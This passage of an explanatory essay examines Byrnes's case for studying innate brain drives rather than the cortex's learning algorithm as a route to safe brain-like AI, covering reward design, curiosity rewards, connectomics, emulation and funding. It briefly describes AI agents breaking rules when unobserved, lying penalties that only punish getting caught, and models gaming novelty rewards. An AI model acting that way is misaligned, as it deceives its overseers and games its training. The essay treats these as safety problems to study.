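Understanding the cortex might also help make AI safe. A drive for compassion has to act on learned concepts of people and their feelings. If engineers knew how the cortex stores such concepts, they would have a better idea of where to attach the drive and whether its target would shift as the AI learned. Byrnes expects any attempt to copy Sympathy Reward to face both problems, and knowledge of the hypothalamus alone will not solve them. Engineers who understood the cortex might also be able to read an AI's plans before it carried them out.

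His forecast of a sudden jump strengthens this objection. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that researchers must prepare safety methods and testing procedures before brain-like AI looks important, because there will be no time afterwards. He also warns that an AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. Tests for such a system would be hard to design without knowing how it learns. If the commenter who expects slower progress is right, early knowledge of the algorithm would also give safety researchers years to experiment with weak versions.

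Byrnes can reply that the same knowledge would let tens of thousands of groups build the learner, and few of them would use it to study safety. This is a strong argument against publishing the cortex's learning rule, but a weaker one against studying how an adult cortex represents what it has already learned. Researchers examine the concepts inside trained language models without inventing better ways to train them, and Byrnes thinks a wiring map of the cortex would mostly record the results of learning and reveal the algorithm only indirectly. A funder who accepts premise 4 could therefore still support some work on the cortex, but would have to judge how much each project might reveal about the learning rule.

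## Can drives be understood and used without the learning algorithm?

Work on drives raises the same problem, because a funder also has to judge how much a project on the hypothalamus might reveal about learning. Premise 5, that such projects need not reveal much, could be wrong in two ways. Researchers might be unable to describe a drive properly without describing the learner it acts on, or the description alone might help developers build a more capable AI.

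### One drive, opposite conduct

Suppose an agent has 10 units of food. It can keep them all, or it can keep 6 and use the rest to relieve another agent's distress. A fixed rule sets its reward:

R = units kept + 0.5 × predicted relief

The agent predicts the relief from what it has learned about the world. If it predicts 12 units of relief, sharing is worth 6 + 6 = 12, which beats the 10 it would get from keeping everything, so it shares. If it predicts 4, sharing is worth 6 + 2 = 8, so it keeps everything. The same drive can therefore produce opposite behavior, depending on what the agent has learned.

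The one-line rule for this drive doesn't mention how the agent came to predict relief, so a researcher can describe the drive without the learning algorithm. To know how the agent will behave, the researcher also needs to know how much relief it has learned to expect, but could estimate this by watching its choices, without knowing how it learns. Similarly, a biologist might know every cell in a rat's hypothalamus and still be unable to say whether the rat will help its cagemate, because she doesn't know whether it recognises the cagemate's distress.

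The drives that laboratories have traced in mice can be understood with little knowledge of the learning algorithm, because their main inputs bypass the cortex. Human social drives are much harder to understand this way because, on Byrnes's account, they rely on the predictions of thought assessors.

### When learning has to pause

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the outside world. A video game score is an example, and he thinks almost every reward function in AI research is behaviorist. He believes human social drives also depend on what a person is thinking, so innate circuits must somehow extract information from a learned network.

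Byrnes illustrates the difference with a button. If he presses it, his spouse gets a small bubble tea, and a planet of billions of peaceful aliens disappears. The aliens are so far away that no news of them could ever reach Earth. He would refuse because the thought of their deaths would immediately be unpleasant. An AI with a behaviorist reward function would lose nothing by pressing it, since none of the button's effects would ever change the AI's reward. The AI would also learn from smaller cases that it can gain reward by breaking rules when nobody notices.

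Lying presents the same problem. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that a programmer who tries to penalise lying ends up penalising getting caught, because the penalty applies only to detected lies. To penalise lying itself, the reward function would need access to what the AI believes.

Byrnes proposes that people can feel compassion for someone who is absent because the brain pauses part of its learning. A learned model detects people and their feelings, and the brain updates it only when the senses pick up a real person. At other times the model keeps working but doesn't change.

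The food-sharing agent shows why the pause matters. Suppose it starts by predicting 12 units of relief, but the agent it helps is too far away for it to see the result. If it treats the lack of a sign as zero relief and moves its prediction a quarter of the way towards zero each time, the prediction falls from 12 to 9 and then to 6.75. The agent shares the second time, when sharing is worth 6 + 4.5 = 10.5, still more than 10, but refuses the third time, when sharing is worth about 9.4. If it pauses learning whenever the other agent is absent, the prediction stays at 12 and it keeps helping. The two agents have the same drive and starting knowledge, and differ only in when they learn.

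A full description of sympathy therefore has to include an instruction to the learner. Byrnes told a reader that social instincts are probably more complicated than one term in a reward function. He conceded that some aspects of them might make sense only to someone who understands the learning algorithm in detail, though he thought this unlikely. He also saw a small chance of discovering something he would rather not publish because it could bring AGI sooner. The reader guessed that such a discovery might be a mechanism for learning from few examples.

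Byrnes's own proposal already needs two kinds of control over the learner. Pausing learning reveals little about the brain's learning algorithm, because engineers have for decades switched off learning in one part of a network without knowing how the brain learns. Briefly withdrawing attention from one's own body is more worrying, because explaining how the cortex then settles on somebody else's feelings might require explaining how it settles on any interpretation, which is close to the core of the algorithm.

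### Does one reward suit every learner?

Byrnes defines a reward function as whatever function fills a certain slot in a certain reinforcement learning algorithm. On that definition, a reward's effect depends on the algorithm around it. With unlimited time and full exploration of a small world, most algorithms would produce an agent that maximises its reward. Otherwise, Byrnes says, a trained agent might not care about its reward function or even know that it has one.

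People often act against their own reward functions. Many avoid addictive drugs because they know they would enjoy them too much. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that an agent could treat reward as evidence of what is valuable, rather than as the thing to maximise. Such an agent could have the same reward function as a reckless one, but it would be wary of irreversible actions because later evidence might show that it had been wrong.

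Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), built this dependence into a formal definition. They asked which reward function evolution would choose for a given learner:

r*(A) = the reward function r that maximises E[F(A, r)]

A is the learner, F is its fitness over a lifetime (for instance, the number of meals it eats), and E is the average over the environments it might be born into. Because A appears in the definition, a different learner may need a different reward. The best reward may also differ from fitness. The review *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that a learner with limited reasoning can do better at a task by pursuing a substitute for the task's true reward.

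To test the idea, Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. Closed boxes held food. The agent could open a box, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the next step. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing at each step. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version of the experiment, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life.

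The best reward function in that version gave the agent 0.5 when it had just eaten and both boxes were open. It gave −0.05 in most hungry states but only −0.01 when a box had just opened, so opening boxes was relatively attractive even when they were empty. The agent spent the first half of its life "playing" with the boxes, so it already knew how to get food when food appeared. It ate more over its lifetime than agents with the best reward function based only on eating. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

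Singh and colleagues also found that a small penalty for hunger improved the agent's exploration, because the agent initially valued every action at almost exactly zero. When it tried an action and received −0.01, that action's value dropped below the values of untried ones, so it tried those next. An agent that began with very low estimates would have stuck with what it had already tried. The useful size of the penalty therefore depended on the agent's initial estimates, which nobody could discover by examining the reward function.

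Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, found evidence that rewards can also be portable. They trained a reward function over many simulated lifetimes. Each new agent started untrained, so only the reward function passed from one to the next. In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 attempts. A useful reward function had to draw the agent towards places it had not visited, then back to the goal once the agent had found it.

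Rewards learned in this way also worked for different kinds of agents and when the environment behaved differently. Behaviour copied from one agent to another transferred much less well. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what an agent should try to do, while copied behaviour captures how to do it. The reward takes longer to have an effect because the new agent still has to learn.

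The two experiments suggest that the content of a drive transfers between learners more easily than its exact strength, though both used tiny artificial worlds and so offer only tentative evidence about brains. Byrnes similarly thinks a good set of drives would have adjustable strengths that nobody could work out without trial and error, since people vary in the strength of nearly every drive and do badly at either extreme. If so, neuroscientists could discover the rule behind sympathy without understanding the cortex, but engineers would need a learner to test it on before they could choose its strength.

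The effect of a reward can depend heavily on what the learner already knows. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026), even spurious rewards can improve some language models' mathematics, because training brings out patterns of reasoning that the models had already learned from text.

### Drives that intelligence needs

A drive that researchers can describe separately from the learning algorithm could still be risky to publish if it makes an AI more capable. Byrnes's three groups of drives help to judge the risk. The drives that programmers invent, such as a reward for a growing bank balance, matter little to premise 5 because nobody has to study a brain to write them. That leaves the drives that intelligence needs and all other human drives, including the social ones.

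Curiosity is his main example of a drive that intelligence needs, and Singh and colleagues review evidence that animals have it innately. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Rewards an animal has learned to associate with food stop motivating it when food no longer follows them, but the chance to explore kept motivating animals without any such pairing.

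Machine-learning researchers needed something similar for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game in which the player has to climb down ladders and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. A program that learns only from points gets no reward for anything it is likely to do by chance, so it has nothing to learn from. DeepMind's best-known Atari program scored zero on the game in 2015, although it matched or beat people at many others.

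Researchers solved the problem by adding a reward for novelty. In a method that OpenAI introduced in 2018, a network with fixed random connections turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers, and its error becomes the reward:

r = r_game + β × (prediction error)

The error is large for a screen the program has never seen and shrinks as the screen becomes familiar, so the program keeps looking for new rooms. β sets how much novelty counts relative to points. With this reward, the program beat the average human score without watching anyone play.

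*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) removed the points and left curiosity as the only reward. Its agents still made progress in a range of simulated worlds. The study also found that an agent able to produce randomness can reward itself without making progress. For example, an agent with the remote control of a television that showed random pictures could change channels forever.

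Developers now use similar rewards to train language models, where it is harder to say what counts as new. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that some methods reward surprising words, which a model can exploit by writing nonsense. The method i-MENTOR scores the novelty of a whole chain of reasoning and gives a bonus only when the answer is wrong. *ExTra* (2026) uses software that converts sentences into numbers to measure how much two chains of reasoning differ in meaning. Some developers give a model extra reward for reaching the right answer in an unusual way.

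These results show that knowledge about rewards can increase capability, which contradicts any simple version of premise 5. Byrnes accepts this and counts curiosity as an exception. He thinks an AGI would need the drive mainly early in training, because it would later learn that information helps with almost any goal and seek it anyway.

He also thinks curiosity would not be enough. A curious AI might spend forever finding patterns in clouds, or in a simple mathematical rule that generates endless complexity, and ignore people. So he adds a drive to attend to things like human speech. Engineers already have good speech detectors, so a neuroscientist who traced the human version would probably give them little they don't already have.

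Curiosity is a harder case. AI researchers developed their versions without a map of the brain's curiosity circuit, which suggests that such a map would teach them little. But children do not usually spend their lives changing TV channels to see something new, so the brain may have a much better way to tell useful novelty from noise. If it does, discovering that method could be valuable to any AI laboratory.

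### Intelligence without the usual social instincts

Byrnes thinks that social drives add little capability, mainly because some people with psychopathic traits are intelligent. They can correctly explain what honour or justice requires, but it doesn't motivate them. Byrnes cites an account in Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test* of classes that tried to teach psychopaths empathy and only made them better at faking it. In his view, an intelligent agent can understand and manipulate a person much as it can a car engine.

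Byrnes also cites autistic people and people with schizophrenia, who often have unusual social drives. Another example is a patient known as SM, who lost her amygdala to a rare disease and has almost no negative social emotions. All of these people have general intelligence. Byrnes guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

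These cases are good evidence that a person can be intelligent without much compassion or guilt, but weaker evidence about social instincts as a whole. Children who later show psychopathic traits still generally listen to speech, learn to talk and copy adults. SM probably lost her amygdala during childhood, after she had learned to speak. Byrnes thinks these groups have the same social circuits as other people, with some drives much weaker or stronger.

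Byrnes also draws his examples from people who are already competent. They show that someone with weak social drives can be brilliant, but they don't rule out that weak social drives hinder people on average. Many autistic people excel at science, for example, but some autistic children learn to speak late or never do. Reduced attention to voices might contribute to these language difficulties, or the same differences in brain development might cause both.

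A drive can make learning much faster even if intelligence doesn't require it. Showing that social drives are unnecessary for intelligence therefore wouldn't establish Premise 5, which requires that knowledge of these drives would not help developers much. Similarly, a person can learn mathematics without a teacher, but few people get very far that way.

### Learning by watching others

Social drives could speed up learning partly by making children want to watch and copy others, which would save a great deal of trial and error. Suppose a child is trying to open a box that needs five moves in the right order, with four possible moves at each step. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, so a child who tries them at random without repeating any will need about 500 attempts on average. A child who watches an adult open the box may need only one.

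In Asterisk, Marblestone describes how innate signals could lead children towards this kind of learning. An innate interest in faces helps a baby learn where a caretaker is looking. The baby can then attend to the same thing, which helps it imitate the caretaker and understand what other people think. The young finches that practise until they match a tutor's song depend even more clearly on a drive to copy.

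If drives like these explain much of why people learn quickly, a researcher who worked out the details would know how to build a more capable AI. The reader who questioned Byrnes feared something close to this. Byrnes's own safety plan includes one such drive, because he would make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding so that the AI could develop sympathy. The same reward would encourage the AI to learn from people.

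It is unclear how much of human learning speed comes from rewards. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* accepted that reward functions affect how quickly people learn, but argued that they explain little of why people learn to drive so much faster than machines do. The reader pointed instead to years of everyday experience, evolution, and roads that engineers have redesigned for human eyes and habits over more than a century.

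Language models weaken the worry further, because they already learn by copying people, on a far larger scale than any child, and their developers didn't need to understand why children imitate. Understanding the human drive to imitate would matter more for the AI that Byrnes has in mind, which would learn from its own experience and from watching videos. It would have to choose what to watch and which actions to copy, and good innate guidance might save it a lot of time.

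Marblestone thinks AI researchers have barely explored training signals. If those signals are the main thing AI still lacks, discovering the brain's version would increase capability as well as safety. Studying drives is fairly harmless only if Byrnes is right that the missing piece is the learning algorithm, so evidence against premise 4 may also be evidence against premise 5.

Training signals include more than rewards. Marblestone says the steering subsystem controls both what the learning subsystem learns from and when it learns. Byrnes lists signals that help organise the learning regions among the things an AGI might need, but says little about them. They might include an error signal that goes to only one area of cortex, or a setting for how fast that area learns. Such signals could be more useful to someone building a learner than the rule behind compassion.

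### Which drives look separable

No experiment has measured how much an account of any human drive would help AI developers. The table gives rough judgments based on the evidence and arguments above.

| Drive or signal | Can researchers describe it without the learning algorithm? | Would the description make AI more capable? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, thirst, the need for touch | Yes, apart from learned responses such as those to familiar food | Hardly |
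| Sympathy and the desire for approval | Mostly, if they can treat learned predictions as inputs and say when those predictions should stop changing | Probably little |
| Attention to faces and speech | Yes | Yes, but engineers already have adequate detectors |
| Curiosity | Yes, as a rule about novelty or prediction errors | Yes, if the brain's version is better than existing ones |
| Imitation and following another's gaze | Partly, because they work by directing what the learner learns | Possibly a good deal, for an AI that learns from experience |
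| Signals that control when and where the cortex learns | Probably not | Probably |

Premise 5 therefore holds best for the drives that Byrnes most wants to understand. Sympathy and approval depend on the learner mainly through the concepts it has acquired, and a researcher can refer to those concepts without knowing how the cortex formed them. His proposed shift of attention is the most likely exception.

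The premise is weakest for drives that help children learn from other people, which are also social instincts. Anyone studying why people care about one another could not entirely avoid these drives, because the same detectors for faces and voices probably serve both caring and learning. If a researcher traced the fibres from such a detector, as Byrnes recommends, some might lead to the cells behind compassion and others to circuits that signal to the cortex whom to watch and when to learn.

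## Shared brain maps, laboratories and money

Tracing fibres from one group of cells at a time is slow. Byrnes has read hundreds of papers by neuroscientists who do it, and says he would happily give up twenty brain-scanning papers for one tracing paper. The faster alternative is a connectome, a map of every neuron and connection in a piece of brain. Anyone can use a published connectome, including people who want to build a powerful AI, so Premise 5 depends partly on what those people could learn from it.

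### How researchers make a connectome

In the established method, researchers preserve the structure of a dead animal's brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, about a thousandth of the width of a hair. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope, because ordinary light microscopes can't resolve the thinnest fibres or the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes fuses two neurons or breaks one into pieces, so people check and correct its work, a stage called proofreading.

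Proofreading has been the main expense in mapping brains. Balwit reports in *Barcoding Brains* that researchers spent more than $40 million mapping the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons, about 95 per cent of it on human proofreading. Software has improved since then. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that proofreading mammalian tissue now costs about as much as imaging it. They estimate that the price per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first connectome, of a worm, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so mapping its brain at $100 per neuron would still cost $7 billion.

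Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope, rather than an electron microscope, can resolve the synapses. Researchers soak a slice of brain in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. When they rinse it, the gel swells evenly and pulls the proteins apart. E11 Bio, a nonprofit laboratory in California, also gives each neuron a barcode. Harmless viruses carry a set of small protein tags into the brain, and each neuron makes a random selection of them, which the researchers read with coloured dyes. Seventeen tags, each present or absent, would allow 2¹⁷ = 131,072 selections. Neighbouring neurons should therefore rarely match, so software can use the tags to decide whether two fragments belong to the same cell.

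*Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* describes a pilot on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Barcodes made automatic tracing of the labelled neurons eight times more accurate, and software used them to reconnect fibres across gaps of hundreds of microns. The same dyes can mark other molecules, which electron microscopes mostly don't show.

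### What a map would show

Byrnes thinks maps would help the study of drives far more than the study of the cortex. In his view, a map of the cortex would mostly record what an animal had learned, like a copy of a trained network without the program that trained it, while the wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be much closer to the innate design. Few laboratories trace circuits there unless a disease makes them important, as obesity did for hunger. Cheap maps would fill in the rest, although Byrnes expects researchers would still have to do a great deal of interpretation and follow-up experimentation.

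It is hard to infer a learning rule from a map of finished wiring, because different rules can produce the same connection strength. For example, a connection could go from 0 to 0.5 by gaining 0.1 on each of five occasions when the two neurons fired together, or by closing half the gap to 1 after a single reward.

*Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) gives a more realistic case. Its simulated neurons learned a task through backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, while a second rule moved synapses between branches of each neuron. The researchers set aside how real brains learn and asked only whether training by any means would produce brain-like arrangements of synapses. If training by any means can produce them, finding those arrangements in a real cortex doesn't identify the learning rule that produced them. According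 to the paper, no technology yet exists for tracking how synapses move as an animal learns.

Wiring can still narrow the possibilities. In 2019 Alessandro Motta, Manuel Berning and colleagues mapped a small piece of mouse cortex and looked at pairs of synapses that joined the same two neurons. Both synapses in a pair have experienced the same activity, so a rule that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together should leave them similar in size. The researchers used the pairs that fitted this pattern to set an upper limit on how much of the circuit such strengthening could have shaped.

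The largest map of mouse cortex so far came out of Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA hoped to improve machine learning by working out how the cortex computes, which is exactly the purpose that worries Byrnes. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in four visual areas while a mouse watched natural videos. They then sliced and reconstructed the same cubic millimetre of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have so far proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

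Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) presented the combined data in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Using data from the same mouse, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* that neurons with similar responses to the videos tend to connect to one another. This rule describes connections in an adult brain, and many learning rules could produce them. As Byrnes would have predicted, AI developers have not taken a new learning algorithm from the project, though one cubic millimetre from one adult mouse is a limited trial.

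Jain and Lichtman (2026), two leaders in connectomics, argue in *From Pixels to Minds* that connectomes could show the "structural basis of learning rules" and help engineers design more powerful AI that needs less data. They also propose comparing the connectomes of animals at different ages and after different kinds of learning. Viren Jain runs the connectomics team at Google, which also builds some of the strongest AI models, so the people best placed to use a finding about learning rules would see it early.

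That proposal is the best reason to doubt Byrnes's argument, which assumes that a map shows a brain at only one moment. If mapping became cheap enough to compare twenty young mice with twenty trained ones, researchers could see which connections experience had changed and test learning rules against the differences. Biologists have already mapped worms at several stages of development. Cheaper maps would most help the study of drives, but they would also make these comparisons practical.

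Maps may also be less informative about drives than Byrnes hopes, because hypothalamic cells communicate partly through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act far from any synapse. After a mouse's hunger cells fall silent, a signal that depends on neuropeptide Y keeps it eating, and a plain wiring diagram would not show that signal. Jain and Lichtman point out that biologists have had the wiring of the worm's 300 or so neurons for about forty years and still can't explain its behaviour from it. Byrnes would like maps that also record neuropeptides and their receptors, which barcoding might make possible.

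*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) shows how much can depend on what a brain map leaves out. The researchers modelled the fly's mushroom body. They supplied the learning rule themselves, making dopamine weaken connections that had just been active. They then compared the real wiring with a control version under 200 combinations of properties that a connectome doesn't record. The real wiring did better in 51 per cent of the combinations, and in 88 per cent of the 95 in which the model learned well. But recordings from living flies point to combinations in which the model with the real wiring fails.

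Some brain wiring may be useful to engineers even if they learn nothing from it about how brains learn. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes networks copied from the fly's visual system. In one version, the researchers left the copied part unchanged and trained only a final decision layer. A company might use such a design in a small camera, but that gain in capability would be minor compared with the general learning algorithm that Byrnes fears.

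### Five brains in five years

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (August 2025), Marblestone and Andrew Payne asked the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map five mammal brains and publish the maps openly. Payne leads E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio, so both know the technology well and have a stake in it.

The chosen animals have contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, somewhat as ants do. The other two are a male and a female laboratory mouse. Marblestone and Payne call these five species, but there are four, since the two mice are the same species. Their yearly goals give no date for the female mouse.

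| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes and a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres |
| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, with cell types and the main neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Labels for reward circuits, and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Maps of the other three species, and a public event to search them for steering circuits |
| 5 | Final data, access for outside scientists, and a workshop on medical and computing uses |

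The budget comes to $30 million per brain. For a mouse, that is about 43 cents per neuron, more than 200 times cheaper than the per-neuron cost of the work on zebrafish. About $50 million would buy equipment, and Marblestone and Payne expect each further brain to cost less because the same machines can map it. They argue that existing maps of cortex can't guide the design of AI motives because they leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward and social behavior.

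Comparing species is a sensible way to look for social circuits, but the sample is small. If a connection appeared in the vole but not in the male mouse, it could be typical of voles or unique to that one animal. Voles also differ from mice in many ways besides pair-bonding. Researchers would still have to switch the cells on and off in living animals to test what the connection does. The maps would mainly help them decide where to look, which could save years.

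The plan also serves purposes unrelated to kindness. Marblestone and Payne promise the US Department of Energy a wiring template for neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons to use less power. Such chips would not reveal how the cortex learns, but they could make any AI cheaper to run, and Byrnes already worries that a brain-like AGI could spread quickly on existing chips. Mapping whole brains also means publishing maps of the cortex along with those of the hypothalamus. A funder who takes Premise 5 seriously could ask for maps of the hypothalamus, the brainstem and their nearest neighbours first, but would lose many of the fibres that connect drives to learned concepts.

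Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, and estimates of how long it will take vary widely. Balwit cites an estimate of about 15 years and $10 billion from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, while E11 Bio expects to need five years and $100 million. In 2023 Byrnes thought it "not crazy" to hope for whole primate brains in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that had just released the fly connectome replied that a mouse would take about a decade if things went well, and primates a few decades. Byrnes answered that he had described a hope, not a prediction, and that barcoding might change these timelines.

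The engineer's estimate looks more accurate as of the end of 2026. E11 Bio's pilot covered one 50,000th of a mouse brain. Marblestone and Payne's first-year goal is a thousand times larger than the pilot, and the whole mouse brain they want a year later is 50 times larger again. The biggest project under way is a 10-cubic-millimetre map, which Google Research estimates is 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain. It is one of 11 projects in BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. According to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, the project will map the hippocampal formation, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning subsystem.

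### Emulating a whole brain

A complete human connectome would also be a step towards whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for models that reproduce the internal processes that cause a brain's behaviour. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down. An emulation of her would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

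Byrnes would like to see emulation arrive before any other kind of AGI, because people would know roughly what they were getting. An emulation of a kind and sensible person should be kind and sensible too, and nobody would have to design its drives or train it from scratch. Many copies could run at high speed and work on AI alignment for what felt to them like centuries. Governments might allow emulations and ban every other AGI. A reader of his post added that an emulation too slow for practical work might still help an AI learn what people value.

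Byrnes doubts that emulation can come before brain-like AGI, because a connectome leaves out too much. Gene activity, neuropeptides and the glial cells that surround neurons may all matter, and nobody can simulate everything, so researchers would have to know which details count. He thinks that anyone who knew this would also know enough to build a brain-like AGI, and that somebody probably would. If complete human connectomes already existed when researchers learned this, the two technologies might arrive at nearly the same time. With luck and very good secrecy, there could then be a few years in which only emulations existed.

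The order of research also matters for brain emulation. If neuroscientists understood the cortex but not the hypothalamus, an emulation might keep a person's intelligence but have the wrong drives. Byrnes suggests that researchers might run such an emulation for a minute at a time and ask it what felt wrong.

Brain emulation is still a distant goal, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Models based on the fly's connectome can predict some neural responses involved in feeding and grooming, but nobody has simultaneously recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons.

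One critic argues that emulation research is harmful by default. A successful emulation would be valuable, but researchers would first produce partial ones, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron or of a small patch of cortex. AI companies are good at finding uses for such pieces, even without a whole emulated person. The critic therefore expects a project to do great good if it solves almost everything, but harm if it stops between 5 and 95 per cent of the way, as most would because emulation is so difficult.

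The critic considers several ways to avoid this problem. Researchers could fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, but that would add inhuman parts to the copy and make it more useful to AI companies. A single secret project would probably leak. Modelling only fast electrical signals would avoid revealing how neurons learn, but the result would behave like a person for perhaps a minute, and something comparable is already possible with language models.

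Connectomics is a possible exception, and the critic cites Byrnes's argument for it. The critic believes "a little bit" that mapping could be helpful on balance if researchers don't also try to work out the learning algorithm. It is hard to hold a field to that condition, because a laboratory that stops at the map can't stop others from continuing. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn from small animals how structure determines function and then apply the results to mammalian maps, which would produce the partial emulations the critic fears.

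### Who studies which part of the brain

Byrnes claims that nearly all of the best algorithm-minded neuroscientists study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. How much a small shift of researchers could achieve depends on whether he is right. He thinks these neuroscientists take an interest in the brainstem only where it feeds directly into the learning regions, as the dopamine neurons do.

He gives no figures, and "the best" researchers or those with a talent for algorithms would be hard to count. The large maps offer a rough check, since the cubic millimetre from MICrONS, a similar map of human tissue, E11 Bio's pilot and the 10-cubic-millimetre project all cover cortex or hippocampus. Most of the brain areas where researchers have successfully compared artificial networks with recordings are also in those regions. This fits the claim about people who build mathematical models, but it is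 weaker evidence about neuroscience as a whole, where large groups study appetite, sleep, aggression and parenting, and where the whole-brain cell atlases gave the hypothalamus and brainstem a prominent place.

A better test would be easy to run. Someone could take the grants in the NIH's public database that propose computational models and sort them by brain region. The result would still leave out private funding, which has grown quickly.

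The Astera Institute, which employs Byrnes, is an example. It committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme on how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour (Astera, 2025). Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the cortex represents faces, leads the programme. Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder and chief executive, then announced over $1 billion for the coming decade to build AGI from the principles of biological intelligence, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026). George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier helped to develop a theory of how the neocortex learns.

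McCaleb wants the two programmes to run "in tight integration", with discoveries about the brain guiding the engineers. The problems he lists for George's team include learning continuously from experience and working out which actions led to a reward, both functions of the learning algorithm. Byrnes rates research on that algorithm minus five stars. Byrnes's employer has committed roughly $160 million a year to understanding how the brain produces intelligence and building AI on the same principles, more than five times what Marblestone and Payne ask for.

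McCaleb presents the work as a contribution to safety because systems built on biological principles might be more naturally aligned with how people think. That alignment would also require the right drives on Byrnes's account, but McCaleb's announcement doesn't mention Byrnes or social instincts. Astera publishes its results, data and methods, and says "We will be delighted if others take our ideas and build on them". That policy would suit research on drives, but it would make it hard to withhold a discovery about the cortex.

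In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million for AI inspired by the human brain, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish wants to build models that use far less power than language models. One of its neuroscientists has described collecting data at scales from the smallest structures upwards to help find the brain's core algorithm. Marblestone and Payne argue that companies won't pay for an open connectome because they couldn't keep most of the benefit. Flourish's funding suggests that companies will pay for private brain data if they expect it to lead to an algorithm.

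By contrast, public money has declined. The NIH's share of the BRAIN Initiative, the main US programme for tools to study the brain, fell from $680 million in fiscal year 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. Much of the earlier money came from a 2016 law whose yearly payments were declining. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, work on MICrONS data contributed to BRAIN CONNECTS, which aims to map the whole mouse brain and, in less detail, a human brain. Tools built to study the cortex have thus helped make maps of the hypothalamus possible, and tools built for the hypothalamus could also help research on the cortex.

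### Adding money or moving it

Someone persuaded by Byrnes could pay for more work on drives or try to shift resources away from research on the cortex. Imaginary figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose that research on drives needs another $1 billion and gets $20 million a year, while research on the cortex needs $4 billion and gets $400 million a year. A funder then adds $80 million a year to research on drives.

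| Where the $80 million comes from | Years until drives are understood | Years until the cortex is understood |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 10 |
| New money, none of which helps cortex research | 10 | 10 |
| New money, a quarter of it for tools that help both | 10 | 9.5 |
| Money taken from cortex research | 10 | 12.5 |
| Money taken from cortex research, half of which other funders replace | 10 | 11.1 |

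New money accounts for most of the effect in every case, because the neglected field starts with so little. Shared tools bring forward the discovery Byrnes would like to delay, but only slightly in this example. Moving money adds time, but other funders can cancel much of it. The last column is less reliable than the middle one because discoveries don't arrive in proportion to spending, especially if understanding the cortex depends on a single idea.

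Astera and Flourish spend so much on brain-like AI that taking $30 million a year from public research on the cortex would hardly slow the search for its algorithm, but it would reduce work on epilepsy and dementia. Marblestone and Payne avoid such a cut by asking Congress to increase the budget of the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic science outside medicine. While budgets are shrinking, though, a new programme may still take money from older ones.

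Researchers are harder to replace than money. When a student with a gift for algorithms chooses to study the hypothalamus instead of the cortex, a small field gains a researcher and a large field loses one. The laboratory she turned down will probably fill the place, but perhaps with someone less able. In 2023 Byrnes complained about where such people work, and none of the large budgets announced since then gives them much reason to change fields.
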